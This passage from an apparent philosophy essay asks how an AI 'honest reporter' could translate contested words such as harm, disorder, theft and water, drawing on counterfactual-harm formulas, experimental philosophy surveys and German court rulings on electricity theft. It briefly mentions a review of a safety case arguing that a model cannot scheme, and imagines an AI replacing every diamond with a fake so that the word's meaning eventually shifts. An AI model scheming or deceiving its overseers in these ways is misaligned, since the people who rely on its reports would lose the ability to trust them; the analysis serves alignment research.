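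Wakefield borrows from Putnam to explain "function". On his account, people began with clear examples, such as eyes seeing and hearts pumping, and supposed that some hidden process explained why these organs seem designed for their work. Darwin later identified that process as natural selection. William Harvey could therefore discover the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing what makes anything a function. Wakefield calls this view black-box essentialism. Fagerberg, in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, rejects it as an account of disorder. Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Even if he is right about dysfunction, the hidden process explains only that half of the definition, because no such process makes a dysfunction harmful.

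Boorse (2024) objects to the harm condition because pathologists, whose use of "disease" he treats as authoritative, recognise subclinical disease, which the patient hasn't noticed and which may not have done any damage yet. Wakefield replies that Boorse confuses disease of a part with disease of the whole organism, and biological pathology with medical pathology. The cook known as Typhoid Mary infected other people without falling ill herself. A reporter could truthfully say that she carried the bacterium and that it wasn't making her ill. But to say whether she had a disorder, the reporter would have to know whether the person asking uses the word as pathologists do or as Wakefield does.

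Philosophers have been "notably skeptical" of the harmful-dysfunction analysis, according to the description of Faucher and Forest's collection *Defining Mental Disorder*, but the analysis does separate whether a mechanism has failed from whether the failure is harmful. A model might be able to identify the failure better than anyone. Wakefield leaves the question of harm to social values, so the same dysfunction could be a disorder in one society and not in another.

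### Two drugs that save eighty

Wakefield's definition relies on the word "harm", which needs a definition too. On the most widely accepted one, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. For a simple case with a limited number of possible outcomes, it is:

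harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y what happened. ā is the default action we compare a with, Yā is the outcome it would have had, and U measures how well off the person is. For each outcome y* that the default might have had, we multiply its probability, given everything that actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been, and then add up these terms. If the person would have been worse off, the term is zero, so a possible benefit can't cancel a possible harm.

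In their main example, 50 of 100 patients would recover untreated. Drug A saves 30 of the other 50 and kills nobody. Drug B saves 40 of the other 50 but causes an allergic reaction that kills 10 patients who would have recovered.

| | Recover, of the 50 who would recover untreated | Recover, of the 50 who would die untreated | Total recovered | Harmed, compared with no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
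| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Drug A | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 10 |

Twenty patients die after taking drug B, and ten of them would have recovered untreated. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and we know nothing else about a patient who died, the formula gives a harm of 0.5 for that patient, or 10 over all twenty deaths. Drug B also benefits 40 people, so its benefits exceed its harms by 30, the same margin as for drug A. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless systematically favour a drug like A.

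A clinical trial couldn't distinguish the two drugs, because each would show 80 recoveries out of 100. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a randomised trial doesn't reveal what share of people a treatment harms, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. With these numbers, either drug could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20 patients. A model that understood the allergy could know that the figure for drug B is 10. So people can be badly wrong about the factual part of "harm". A human simulator with only the trial results would say that the drugs are equally harmful, while the honest reporter would say that they aren't.

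Richens and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, engineers can't reliably teach a system to avoid harm by scoring each combination of circumstances, action and outcome. For any such score, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the best-scoring action is needlessly harmful. The system would need to consider what would have happened otherwise, which isn't part of the score.

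### Who chooses the baseline

Suppose the doctor gives the patients nothing instead of drug A. This harms nobody if the baseline is no treatment, because every patient fares as they would have anyway, but it harms 30 if the baseline is drug A. The patients, the disease and the deaths are the same in both calculations, and nothing in the causal model determines which baseline to use. Even drug A harms people if the baseline is drug B. In the model that Richens and colleagues use, where reactions to the two drugs are independent, 16 patients in 100 would die on drug A but recover on drug B.

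They accept this and treat the default action as part of the question. If clinical guidelines require drug A and the doctor gives nothing, they think we naturally compare the result with what would have happened if the doctor had given drug A. If a bystander with no duty of care walks past, they think we compare the result with what would have happened without treatment. The two cases differ only in who owes what to whom, which is an institutional fact of the kind Thomasson discusses. The paper gives no general method for choosing the default. It compares "was the treatment harmful?" to "was the treatment effective?", which also has no answer until somebody specifies an alternative to the treatment.

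Newer definitions also leave the choice of baseline open. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate of an action relative to any alternative that does worse on average. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares having an AI companion either with having none or with having a better-designed one, and a companion might well be harmful by only one of these comparisons. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision in terms of the system's internal model, which is close to what a reporter would translate. That definition also requires a baseline decision as an input.

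### Batman, a cannonball and some golf clubs

The counterfactual account has trouble with what philosophers call pre-emption, where one misfortune happens just before another that would have had the same effect. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so on the simple counterfactual account the heart attack didn't harm him. By the same reasoning, a thief who steals the diamond a minute before another thief would have stolen it does the owner no harm.

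Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with it by using a stronger notion of causation. They also replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of well-being to compare the outcome with. Roughly, an event harms someone if:

1. the person ends up below d, and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

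This account lets us hold some actual facts fixed when we test whether one thing caused another. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we keep that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. For strict harm, the account also requires that the alternative wouldn't in fact have left the person even worse off.

Richens and colleagues get the same verdict in a similar case by ignoring one causal path. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they count the effect of the robbery on Bob but leave out its effect on Eve. They say whoever asks whether Bob was harmed has to decide which paths matter, and they support this with two stories. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. The stories have the same causal structure,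 yet we are inclined to say the theft harmed Bob and the shooting didn't. If that is right, no function of the causal structure alone can correctly translate "harm".

The counterfactual account also has the opposite problem of counting too much as harm. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account counts him as harmed, although Batman has only failed to benefit him. For Beckers and colleagues, Robin isn't harmed, because he had no reason to expect the clubs and so isn't below the default. He would be harmed if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the events and how much each waiter wants the money can be the same. Beckers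 and colleagues offer no general method for setting the default and regard this flexibility as a strength.

Beckers and colleagues' stronger notion of causation creates a new difficulty. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, so their definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. That seems wrong, because nothing the officer did could have saved him. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is whatever medical guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows them never counts as harming anyone, even when a patient dies of a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues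 reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that someone asking about the medicine's own dangers should compare it with no treatment.

Neither definition is clearly better. People probably use "harm" sometimes to mean making a difference and sometimes to mean being responsible for what happened. The objection about the soldier seems stronger if we want the first meaning, and the objection about Batman's heart attack seems stronger if we want the second.

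### When everybody agrees about what happened

Beckers and colleagues describe a realistic dispute about a hospital that uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. Everyone agrees that the patient would probably have lived if a person had read the scan. The family says that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

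As with the courier and the lapsed signing authority, two readings remain possible even though nobody disputes the facts. Philosophers disagree about whether such a question has an answer. As Eggleston explains in *Some Acts Really Harm*, Alastair Norcross accepts only comparative claims, such as that an act left someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. Eggleston defends the ordinary claim that an act simply harms someone. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, holds that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to those questions. Bradley calls the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would abandon it altogether.

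Norcross's view is the easiest for a reporter to follow. The reporter could tell the family that the patient would probably have lived if a person had read the scan, and tell the hospital that more patients would have died if people had read all the scans. Both statements are true, and they don't conflict. Thieme's view might allow a plain yes or no in the many cases where the context makes it obvious which alternative is relevant, as it does for the bystander. But the hospital and the family are in the same situation and disagree about which alternative is relevant.

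Sometimes they would also have to agree on which options existed. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's causal model contains two options, hitting the fence or hitting the stationary car ahead. Bob's model adds a third, alerting him so that he could swerve around the stationary car. If Bob would have managed the swerve, the self-driving car strictly harmed him according to his model but not according to the manufacturer's. A reporter could know whether he would have managed it, but whether to count an option that the designers had ruled out depends partly on what the manufacturer owed him.

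### Harm that goes in a circle

The baseline also causes trouble when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent a trial of treatments for latent tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranked from death (1) to a complete cure without side effects (6):

- Without treatment, one patient in six dies (1) and the rest still have latent tuberculosis (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop an extensively drug-resistant form (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
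- With weak antibiotics, five in six develop a less resistant form (3) and one in six recovers without side effects (6).

Strong antibiotics leave at least half the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average well-being, which can't produce such a cycle. If the ranks measure well-being, all three options average 3.5.

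The circle arises because the baseline changes at each step. If we compared every treatment with no treatment and counted how many people each one harms, we could rank the treatments by number, and a ranking by number can't be circular. Comparing averages also avoids the circle, but it makes drugs A and B equal again, and the reason for defining harm was to capture the difference between them.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, raise a related worry about giving harm extra weight. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of dying. If you treat the six-chamber gun as the default and count a life saved by switching as worth half a life lost by switching, you can end up preferring the gun that is more likely to kill you. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply with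 an example that uses the same numbers, in which cash bail prevents the rearrest of 14 percent of defendants and causes the rearrest of another 12 percent. A judge might reasonably release people anyway, because the state would have caused the harm. They prove that such preferences are consistent if they are defined over what would happen under every option and not just over what does happen.

This seems to answer the charge of incoherence. It also makes the extra weight on harm depend on what the decision-maker values. Richens and colleagues use data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole to show how much this weight can matter. In their model, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day with no extra weight on harm and 17.3 mg with a very large one. A dose with 90 percent less expected harm would be only 2 percent less effective. The reporter could state those percentages, but the chemistry of the drug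 doesn't determine how to weigh them.

Practical guidance usually lists considerations without defining harm. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advice that its AI model Claude weigh, among other things, an action's counterfactual impact and whether Claude is the proximate cause of a harm. These can conflict. If Claude gives dangerous instructions that are freely available elsewhere, its help makes little difference but is still part of what actually happened. The advice leaves such cases to Claude's judgment. *AgentDoG* (2026), which classifies the risks of AI agents, counts opportunities missed through an agent's inaction as a harm, so it measures harm against what would have happened if the agent had done its job.

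### Safe enough for whom

Nothing is free of all risk, so people who call something safe usually mean its risk is below an acceptable level. In the simplest version, we multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity, add up the results, and call the thing safe if the total is no greater than some level L. Estimating the probabilities is a factual matter, and a model may do it much better than its overseers. But someone has to choose L and decide what counts as a harm and how severe each one is.

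The two drugs show why L isn't a property of the thing itself. Drug B kills 10 patients in 100 who would have lived. Someone with an even chance of dying untreated might accept this risk, but nobody would accept it for a headache remedy, even though the allergy is equally common in both cases.

AI companies face the same problem when they argue that a system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own goals and cause severe harm. The reviewers point out that DeepMind's paper never formally defines severe harm. They quote another DeepMind paper that deliberately leaves the threshold to society's "collective risk tolerance". According to that paper, a fatal self-driving car crash wouldn't count as severe, because human drivers already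 cause fatal crashes regularly. So even the severity of a harm depends partly on a baseline of what people already live with.

A company can reasonably decline to set this level for everyone else. But society's tolerance is hard to determine, and an engineer deciding whether to release a model needs a number or at least a rule.

Suppose the SmartVault's model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a plan will lose the diamond. A human simulator that sees only reassuring footage might estimate 1 in a million, so it matters that the estimate comes from the honest reporter. Suppose also that the insurer accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000, while the museum that lent the diamond accepts at most 1 in 100,000. The plan is then safe by the insurer's standard but not by the museum's. If the staff ask on the museum's behalf whether the plan is safe, the museum's contract determines the acceptable risk,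 much as a group's rules determine what counts as money, and the reporter can truthfully answer "no".

People's behaviour can be a misleading guide to the level of risk they accept. The staff may have approved similar plans for years because they believed the chance of a loss was 1 in a million, when it was actually 1 in 10,000. In that case, they never accepted the higher risk, and a reporter that inferred L from their approvals would be telling them they are safe on the basis of their own false beliefs. If the staff had known the true odds when they approved the plans, the same record would be good evidence of what they mean by "safe".

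## Experiments on how people apply these words

Experimenters invent a case, tell people the relevant facts and ask whether the word applies, so that they don't have to rely on judgments people made with the wrong facts. Most have tested natural-kind words such as "water" and "tiger", which the causal theory should fit best. If speakers don't classify even water purely by its hidden essence, there is little reason to expect them to classify thefts that way.

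### A liquid that is and isn't water

Putnam thought that competent speakers would deny that XYZ is water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested this in *Water is and is not H2O* with 600 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read about a Twin Earth counterpart of water, gold or tigers that had a different deeper structure from the kind on Earth. For some participants the counterpart seemed just like the familiar thing, and for others it also looked different. They then chose one of three statements. For the liquid, the choices were that it is water, that it isn't, or that it is water in one sense but not in another, if you think about what being water really means.

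Of the 600, 391 passed two comprehension checks. They gave these answers about the counterparts that looked the same:

| Counterpart of | It is one | It isn't one | It is in one sense and isn't in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tigers | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Only a quarter of participants gave Putnam's answer that the liquid isn't water. When the counterpart also looked different, between 69 and 81 percent said simply that it wasn't water, gold or a tiger. If hidden structure were all that mattered to people, changing the appearance would have made no difference.

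The third statement is a safe choice for anyone who is unsure, so its popularity proves little by itself. In a follow-up, 182 people rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the lookalikes, participants' average agreement was 4.7 with the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.4 with the claim that there is a sense in which it doesn't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4, but some participants may have agreed with only one half.

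Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two separate sets of criteria for water, one based on its obvious features and one on its deeper structure. The liquid on Twin Earth completely meets the first set and completely fails the second, unlike a borderline case such as a stool with a very low back, which is sort of a chair. They think people use the context to choose between the two sets. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) describes one of Tobia and colleagues' later experiments, in which people read about a fish that scientists had made by genetically modifying salmon. People were more inclined to call it a salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one. An AI that knew everything about the fish would therefore still need to know why someone was asking in order to decide whether to call it a salmon.

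People also seem to care about more than chemistry when they classify things they make themselves. Tobia and colleagues cite Malt's 1994 finding that people judged tea to be 91 percent H2O and salt water 83 percent, though presumably they would call only the salt water a kind of water.

Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, compared natural kinds with nominal kinds, whose members are supposed to share a definition and no hidden essence. In two experiments, they varied what people learned about the descriptions that speakers associate with a word and about the causal history of its use. Both kinds of information affected people's judgments about what the concept referred to, with no reliable difference between natural and nominal kinds. They also found that the same person could rely on both, so the mixed results didn't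 come from some people using only descriptions and others using only causal history.

This result is some evidence against using one theory for "gold" and another for "theft", as Schwartz did for "tiger" and "pencil". It also gives the causal theory little support, because the similarity between the words arose partly from people using descriptions to apply natural-kind words too. The two experiments found no reliable difference, but they may have missed a small one.

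### When a mistake lasts long enough

On Kripke's account, the samples used to introduce a word continue to determine what it applies to. Koch and Wiegmann, in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, tested whether people think a word can stop depending on those samples. In two experiments, participants read stories based on Twin Earth in which speakers constantly misapplied words such as "water" or "salt" to a different kind of stuff. Participants tended to judge that the words eventually switched to the new kind.

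If these speakers are right about words, this creates a risk in the SmartVault. Suppose that an AI replaces every diamond in the world with a convincing fake, and people go on calling the fakes diamonds for generations. At first, the honest reporter says that the diamonds are gone. But the deception will eventually change what "diamond" refers to, and the reporter can then truthfully answer that there is a diamond on the pedestal. A reporter could guard against this by translating into the language as people spoke it before the AI did anything strange, but it would then also miss every later change of meaning that people had made for good reasons.

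### Wildebeest with poisonous breath

Devitt and Porter think that many of these experiments use the wrong kind of question. Asking people what a word refers to invites them to theorise about language, and speaking a language well doesn't make anyone good at that. Small changes in the wording of such questions have also had large effects on the answers. It is better to ask whether a sentence containing the word is true, since people who call a sentence true are in effect asserting it themselves, but the experimenter has still chosen the words. Devitt and Porter prefer elicited production, in which people read a story and write their own sentences using the word.

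They hoped this purer test would vindicate Kripke and Putnam. Their story concerned the catoblepas, an animal that researchers in the Middle Ages described as like a bull, with scales on its back, poisonous breath and a head so heavy that it always hung down. Nothing fits that description, but historians have discovered that the researchers had been looking at wildebeest and misunderstood what they saw. If the description theory is true of "catoblepas", catoblepas never existed, but if the causal theory is true, they are wildebeest and still live in Africa.

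Devitt and Porter asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about the catoblepas. Thirty answers implied it was real and 23 implied it wasn't, a split that coin tosses might produce. The experimenters discarded the other 27 as irrelevant or unclear, including one that read, "They were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing as Catoblepas."

Devitt and Porter then asked people whether statements about catoblepas were true. Thirty-four of 38 people said it was true that catoblepas were real animals that people in the Middle Ages had described falsely, and 33 of 40 others said it was true that catoblepas did not really exist. Most people in both groups were very confident. When another 62 people saw both statements, one after the other, half of them contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. Another 40 people saw the two statements side by side.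 Twenty-two chose only the first, 16 only the second, and two chose both.

Training a reporter on people's yes-or-no labels relies on the same kind of question. The reporter would have learned that catoblepas were real if the labellers had seen only "catoblepas were real", and that they were not if the labellers had seen only the opposite wording. Elicited production avoids this bias, but Devitt and Porter lost a third of their answers using it, and the sorting depended a lot on the sorter's judgment. A graduate student who sorted the answers without training agreed with Devitt and Porter on 58 of the 80.

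Devitt and Porter concede that the pure causal theory probably fails for many everyday words. They suggest that biologists, who want to explain things, tie a word like "echidna" to an animal's underlying nature, while people who mainly want something to drink may tie "water" partly to features they can see. When a word is tied to both and the two conflict, there may be no fact about whether it applies. If so, the question of whether a glass of XYZ was water had no definite answer in 1750, and the honest reporter's confident "no" would have been a mistake.

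They also think their own test was faulty. No participant had met the word "catoblepas" before, so it had no settled meaning in the participants' language for the experiment to reveal. They make a similar complaint about stories that are too fantastic. In 1996, Braisby, Franks and Hampton asked people about a cat called Tibby who turned out to be a robot controlled from Mars. One statement said that Tibby was a cat after all and another said that she wasn't, and many people either agreed with both or disagreed with both.

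This explanation is convincing for the catoblepas but would be less so for the courier, because people have used the word "theft" since childhood and a lapsed signing authority is a mundane, familiar problem. If competent speakers contradicted themselves about the courier, it would be hard to attribute the contradiction to the test.

Devitt and Porter also deny that people have two meanings for "water". Speakers who knew of two meanings should hesitate when a question doesn't specify which is meant, but the people in these experiments were confident. Devitt and Porter cite an earlier experiment in which people could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17 percent did, far fewer than chose the two-sense statement in Tobia and colleagues' experiment. The difference may come from the wording, since that statement explained the two senses. People might recognise a distinction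 when somebody offers it to them even if they would never have drawn it themselves. If so, a reporter could help the person asking by mentioning both senses, but it couldn't assume that the person had one of them in mind.

### What people would defer to

None of this shows how people would respond to new information about a social word. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2019) designed a survey to find out, in *Proposition d'une enquête empirique sur les intuitions « externalistes » des locuteurs*. They distinguish three things a speaker can defer to. Burge's patient defers to the experts' definition of "arthritis". Someone who says "game", a word Wittgenstein thought no definition could capture, may defer to how the whole community uses it. Someone who says "gold" may defer to the nature of gold itself, which they rely on present and future scientists to discover.

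De Brabanter and Leclercq imagine a speaker who treats "contract" as Putnam treats "water", although philosophers usually group it with "arthritis". Lawyers in her community have decided that a contract requires written proof or witnesses, but she insists that she and an acquaintance made one by exchanging spoken promises. She thinks the word is supposed to stand for mutual commitment and the lawyers have described it badly.

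In the survey, people first sort pictures into four groups. For "furniture", the pictures show a chair, a bookcase, a piano, a rug and a telephone, and the groups run from "definitely furniture" to "definitely not". They then receive one of several prompts and may sort again. One prompt lists how often American students named each object when Eleanor Rosch asked them in 1975 to list types of furniture, from 90 percent for the chair to 1 percent for the telephone. Others ask for the person's own definition, give one from a dictionary, or describe a future science of furniture that excludes household appliances. Anyone who changes an answer has to say whether they now understand their original meaning better or have switched to another sense of the word.

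The survey described in De Brabanter and Leclercq (2020), *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about "social-kind" terms*, was under way by September 2020 and asked about "rape" as well as "bird". If people revised their classifications after reading that future scientists had excluded some of the current cases, the two philosophers would take this as deference to the nature of the thing. In January 2023, Leclercq and De Brabanter (2023) claimed in a conference talk announcement that their investigations showed the pattern extending to words from the social sciences and everyday language. The announcement contains no figures on how many people revised their answers or for which words.

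Even good figures might not show that people think a category depends on a hidden nature. A person who reads that future scientists have excluded something from a category may change her answer because she respects scientists, whatever she thinks about hidden natures. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, say that people defer to the world by deferring provisionally to those who know it best, so deference to the world and deference to experts are hard to separate in practice. An experiment could try to separate them by telling some people that researchers had discovered something new about contracts, and others that legislators had changed the definition. If both groups revised their answers about later agreements equally, but only the first group also revised its answers about earlier ones, then people would be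 treating the researchers as having found out what contracts had been all along.

Knowing whom people defer to about the meaning of "theft" would help a reporter. It should search for a legal ruling if people defer to lawyers, and study how people use the word if they defer to one another. If some people don't defer at all, it has to ask what they mean.

### Disagreeing with an extraterrestrial

The Moral Twin Earth argument relies on the claim that people whose words differ in meaning can't really disagree about what is right. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe list Horgan and Timmons among many philosophers who infer from a moral disagreement that the two sides can't both be right. Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary speakers also think that two sides who disagree can't both be right.

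In their story, Dylan buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim, who overhears, says that he did. Sam is one of Jim's classmates in one version, and in the others a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial takes his place. In the largest experiment, with 521 people on Mechanical Turk, each person rated one of two statements from 1 to 7. The averages were:

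| Jim's opponent | "They disagree" | "At least one must be incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| An extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |

As the opponent got stranger, people insisted less that somebody had to be mistaken, but they remained almost as sure that the two disagreed. An earlier experiment with 248 people asked whether Jim could appropriately reply "No", and found a similar gap for the extraterrestrial, 5.4 against 3.8. In a third experiment, with 299 people, the gap disappeared when the extraterrestrial made the false historical claim that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter. So people don't just excuse extraterrestrials from being wrong.

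Khoo and Knobe explain this by treating a statement as a proposal about what everyone in the conversation should take for granted. If Cody says "let's get a coffee" and Sally replies "no, let's get a beer", they disagree even though neither has said anything true or false. Jim and the extraterrestrial may both say something true by their own standards and still make proposals that the other can't accept. Elliott and Isserow have a related view, that disagreement lies in people's attitudes.

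These results support Horgan and Timmons's impression that people on the two planets disagree. They count against inferring a shared meaning from that disagreement, since many people seem willing to accept a moral disagreement in which neither side is incorrect. But they don't refute the argument, because an average of 4.2 is close to the midpoint, which suggests that people were divided or unsure. Each person also answered only one of the questions, so the results don't show that anyone held both opinions. And the extraterrestrials' psychology was radically unlike ours, whereas Horgan and Timmons made their twins almost exactly like us. If people judged the twins as they judged Jim's classmate, most would say that one side must be wrong.

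The same goes for the North and South offices in their dispute over the stolen diamond, since their staff are much more like Jim and his classmate than like Jim and the extraterrestrial. If the reporter tells each office that it is right, the reporter will probably contradict what most of the staff believe about their own dispute. The staff could be mistaken, but the reporter would owe them an explanation.

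### How many concepts of a penguin

Anyone who talks about "the" human concept of something assumes that people share one. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues estimated how many different concepts people have of each of ten common animals and ten American politicians. Each of the 1,799 participants saw one target, such as a finch, and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, such as a whale and a penguin. For each pair, they chose which of the two was more similar to the target. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, so they weren't guessing. But two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

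Marti and colleagues then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that adds a new group only if it explains the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity. With about 100 people per word, the model found between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form, it is:

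estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of groups found, n the number of people, f₁ the number of groups with just one member and f₂ the number with two. If many groups have only one member, the sample has probably missed other groups. If 100 people fell into 10 groups, with four groups of one and two groups of two, the estimate would be about 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of this formula and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

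How people are spread across the variants matters more than how many variants there are. If 80 percent of people have one variant and the rest are split evenly among twenty others, two people chosen at random share a variant about 64 percent of the time. If ten variants are equally common, they share one 10 percent of the time. Marti and colleagues estimate the chance that two people share a variant at between 14 and 70 percent for the animals and between 13 and 33 percent for the politicians.

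People didn't notice this variety. When asked how many of 100 other people would give the same answer, they tended to guess about two-thirds, whether the true figure was near zero or near 80 percent. A second experiment asked 1,000 people questions such as whether a finch is smart, and found similar numbers of variants. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

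That last result shows why the problem for a reporter may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful, or whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and still apply "seal" and "finch" to exactly the same animals. Marti and colleagues measured what people associate with a word, which need not affect what it applies to. They also tested only concepts of animals and politicians, and only with people in the United States, so the chance that two people share a concept of theft could be higher or lower.

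The overconfidence probably matters more. Somebody with an unusual idea of ownership will tend to think it is the usual one, and so won't warn the reporter about it. The reporter can't make up for this by answering every question as most people would. Suppose the staff who ask about variant B, where the signer's authority may have lapsed, fall into three equal groups:

| | Did the removal lack authority? | Is every unauthorised removal theft? | Was it theft? |
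|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's answers are consistent. But a reporter that gave the majority's answer to each question would say that the removal lacked authority, that every unauthorised removal is theft, and that this removal wasn't theft. Those answers can't all be true, and together they don't match any group's concept. In variant A, with the forged papers, all three groups would agree that there was a theft, so the reporter could answer without choosing between them.

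### If sixty in a hundred said it was theft

Suppose an experimenter avoids every fault that Devitt and Porter complain of. She describes variant B in full to 1,000 people who know the word well, and 600 say that it was theft. She has learned that usage is divided, so nobody can justify either answer by saying that it is simply what the word means to people. She can also find out how many of the other 400 defer to lawyers by telling them that the company's lawyers call it theft. A reporter needs both of these facts about speakers, and philosophers can't discover them by consulting their own intuitions.

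The experimenter's survey doesn't show that the 600 are right. If "theft" works as Kripke thinks "water" does, a large majority could be wrong. If it works as Thomasson thinks institutional words do, the opinion that counts belongs to the group whose rules are in question, and 1,000 strangers haven't accepted the company's rules. If usage alone determines what the word applies to, a 60 to 40 split seems to leave the question open rather than settle it for the majority. To get from her figures to a correct translation, she needs a theory about whose judgments count and why.

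In their own work, Khoo and Knobe assume that people understand the words they are asked about, but don't assume that people's answers are true. They imagine researchers studying the English word "here". The researchers describe two people in different places, one who says that the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second and one who says that it isn't, and ask participants whether both can be right. The answers could reveal how "here" works even if every participant had false beliefs about physics.

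De Brabanter and Leclercq similarly distinguish speakers' mostly unconscious views about what fixes a word's meaning from philosophers' theories of how speakers ought to use it. They add that philosophers can't ignore speakers' views, since Putnam and Burge themselves relied on intuitions about how people use words. That seems fair, because it would be odd to insist that "contract" referred to the hidden nature of contracts if hardly anyone deferred to that nature.

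Surveys also can't show whether people used to be mistaken or a word has changed its meaning. Devitt and Porter point out that English speakers once called whales fish and now don't. They follow the philosopher John Dupré, who argues that the public changed its usage because it misread the science, and that neither "whale" nor "fish" is really a scientific word. Competent English speakers asked whether whales are fish would have said yes in 1800 and would say no today. Surveys could record exactly when the answers changed without showing whether the speakers of 1800 were wrong about whales or used "fish" for a wider group of animals.

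## How courts and medical bodies have settled new cases

Courts and medical bodies have to decide disputed cases, whereas an experimenter who finds speakers divided over a case can just report the figures. A court has to convict or acquit, and judges have to give written reasons. Expert groups in medicine have to say who has a disease because doctors and insurers act on the answer. The decisions of both record how people with authority over a word dealt with cases that nobody had considered when it came into use. If "theft" and "disease" referred in the way "water" does, at least some of these decisions should have depended on discovering an underlying feature that the earlier cases shared.

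### Electric current

In the 1890s, German prosecutors charged people with stealing electricity. The criminal code defined theft as taking a movable thing (*Sache*) that belongs to someone else. The Reichsgericht, the highest court of the German Empire, held in 1896 and again in 1899 that electricity was not a thing in this sense, because a thing had to be a physical body. Judges could not extend a criminal statute by analogy to conduct that resembled theft, even if it deserved punishment.

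German jurists counted anything that fills space as a body, so a person who tapped someone else's lighting gas was a thief. Forces, such as steam power and water power, didn't count as bodies. Some jurists thought natural scientists would have to say whether electricity was a body or a force. They were waiting for someone to discover the hidden nature of electricity, much as Kripke's speakers wait for chemists. But scientists couldn't discover in a laboratory whether theft requires a body.

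The legislature acted without waiting for the scientists. The parliamentary register, Reichstagsprotokolle's *Elektrizität*, lists the first reading of a bill on 27 February 1900 and the third on 23 March. The resulting law, the *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900), is dated 9 April. It left the definition of theft unchanged and created a separate offence of taking "electrical work" with intent to appropriate it unlawfully. The offence applied only if the offender used a conductor that wasn't meant for drawing current from the installation in the proper way.

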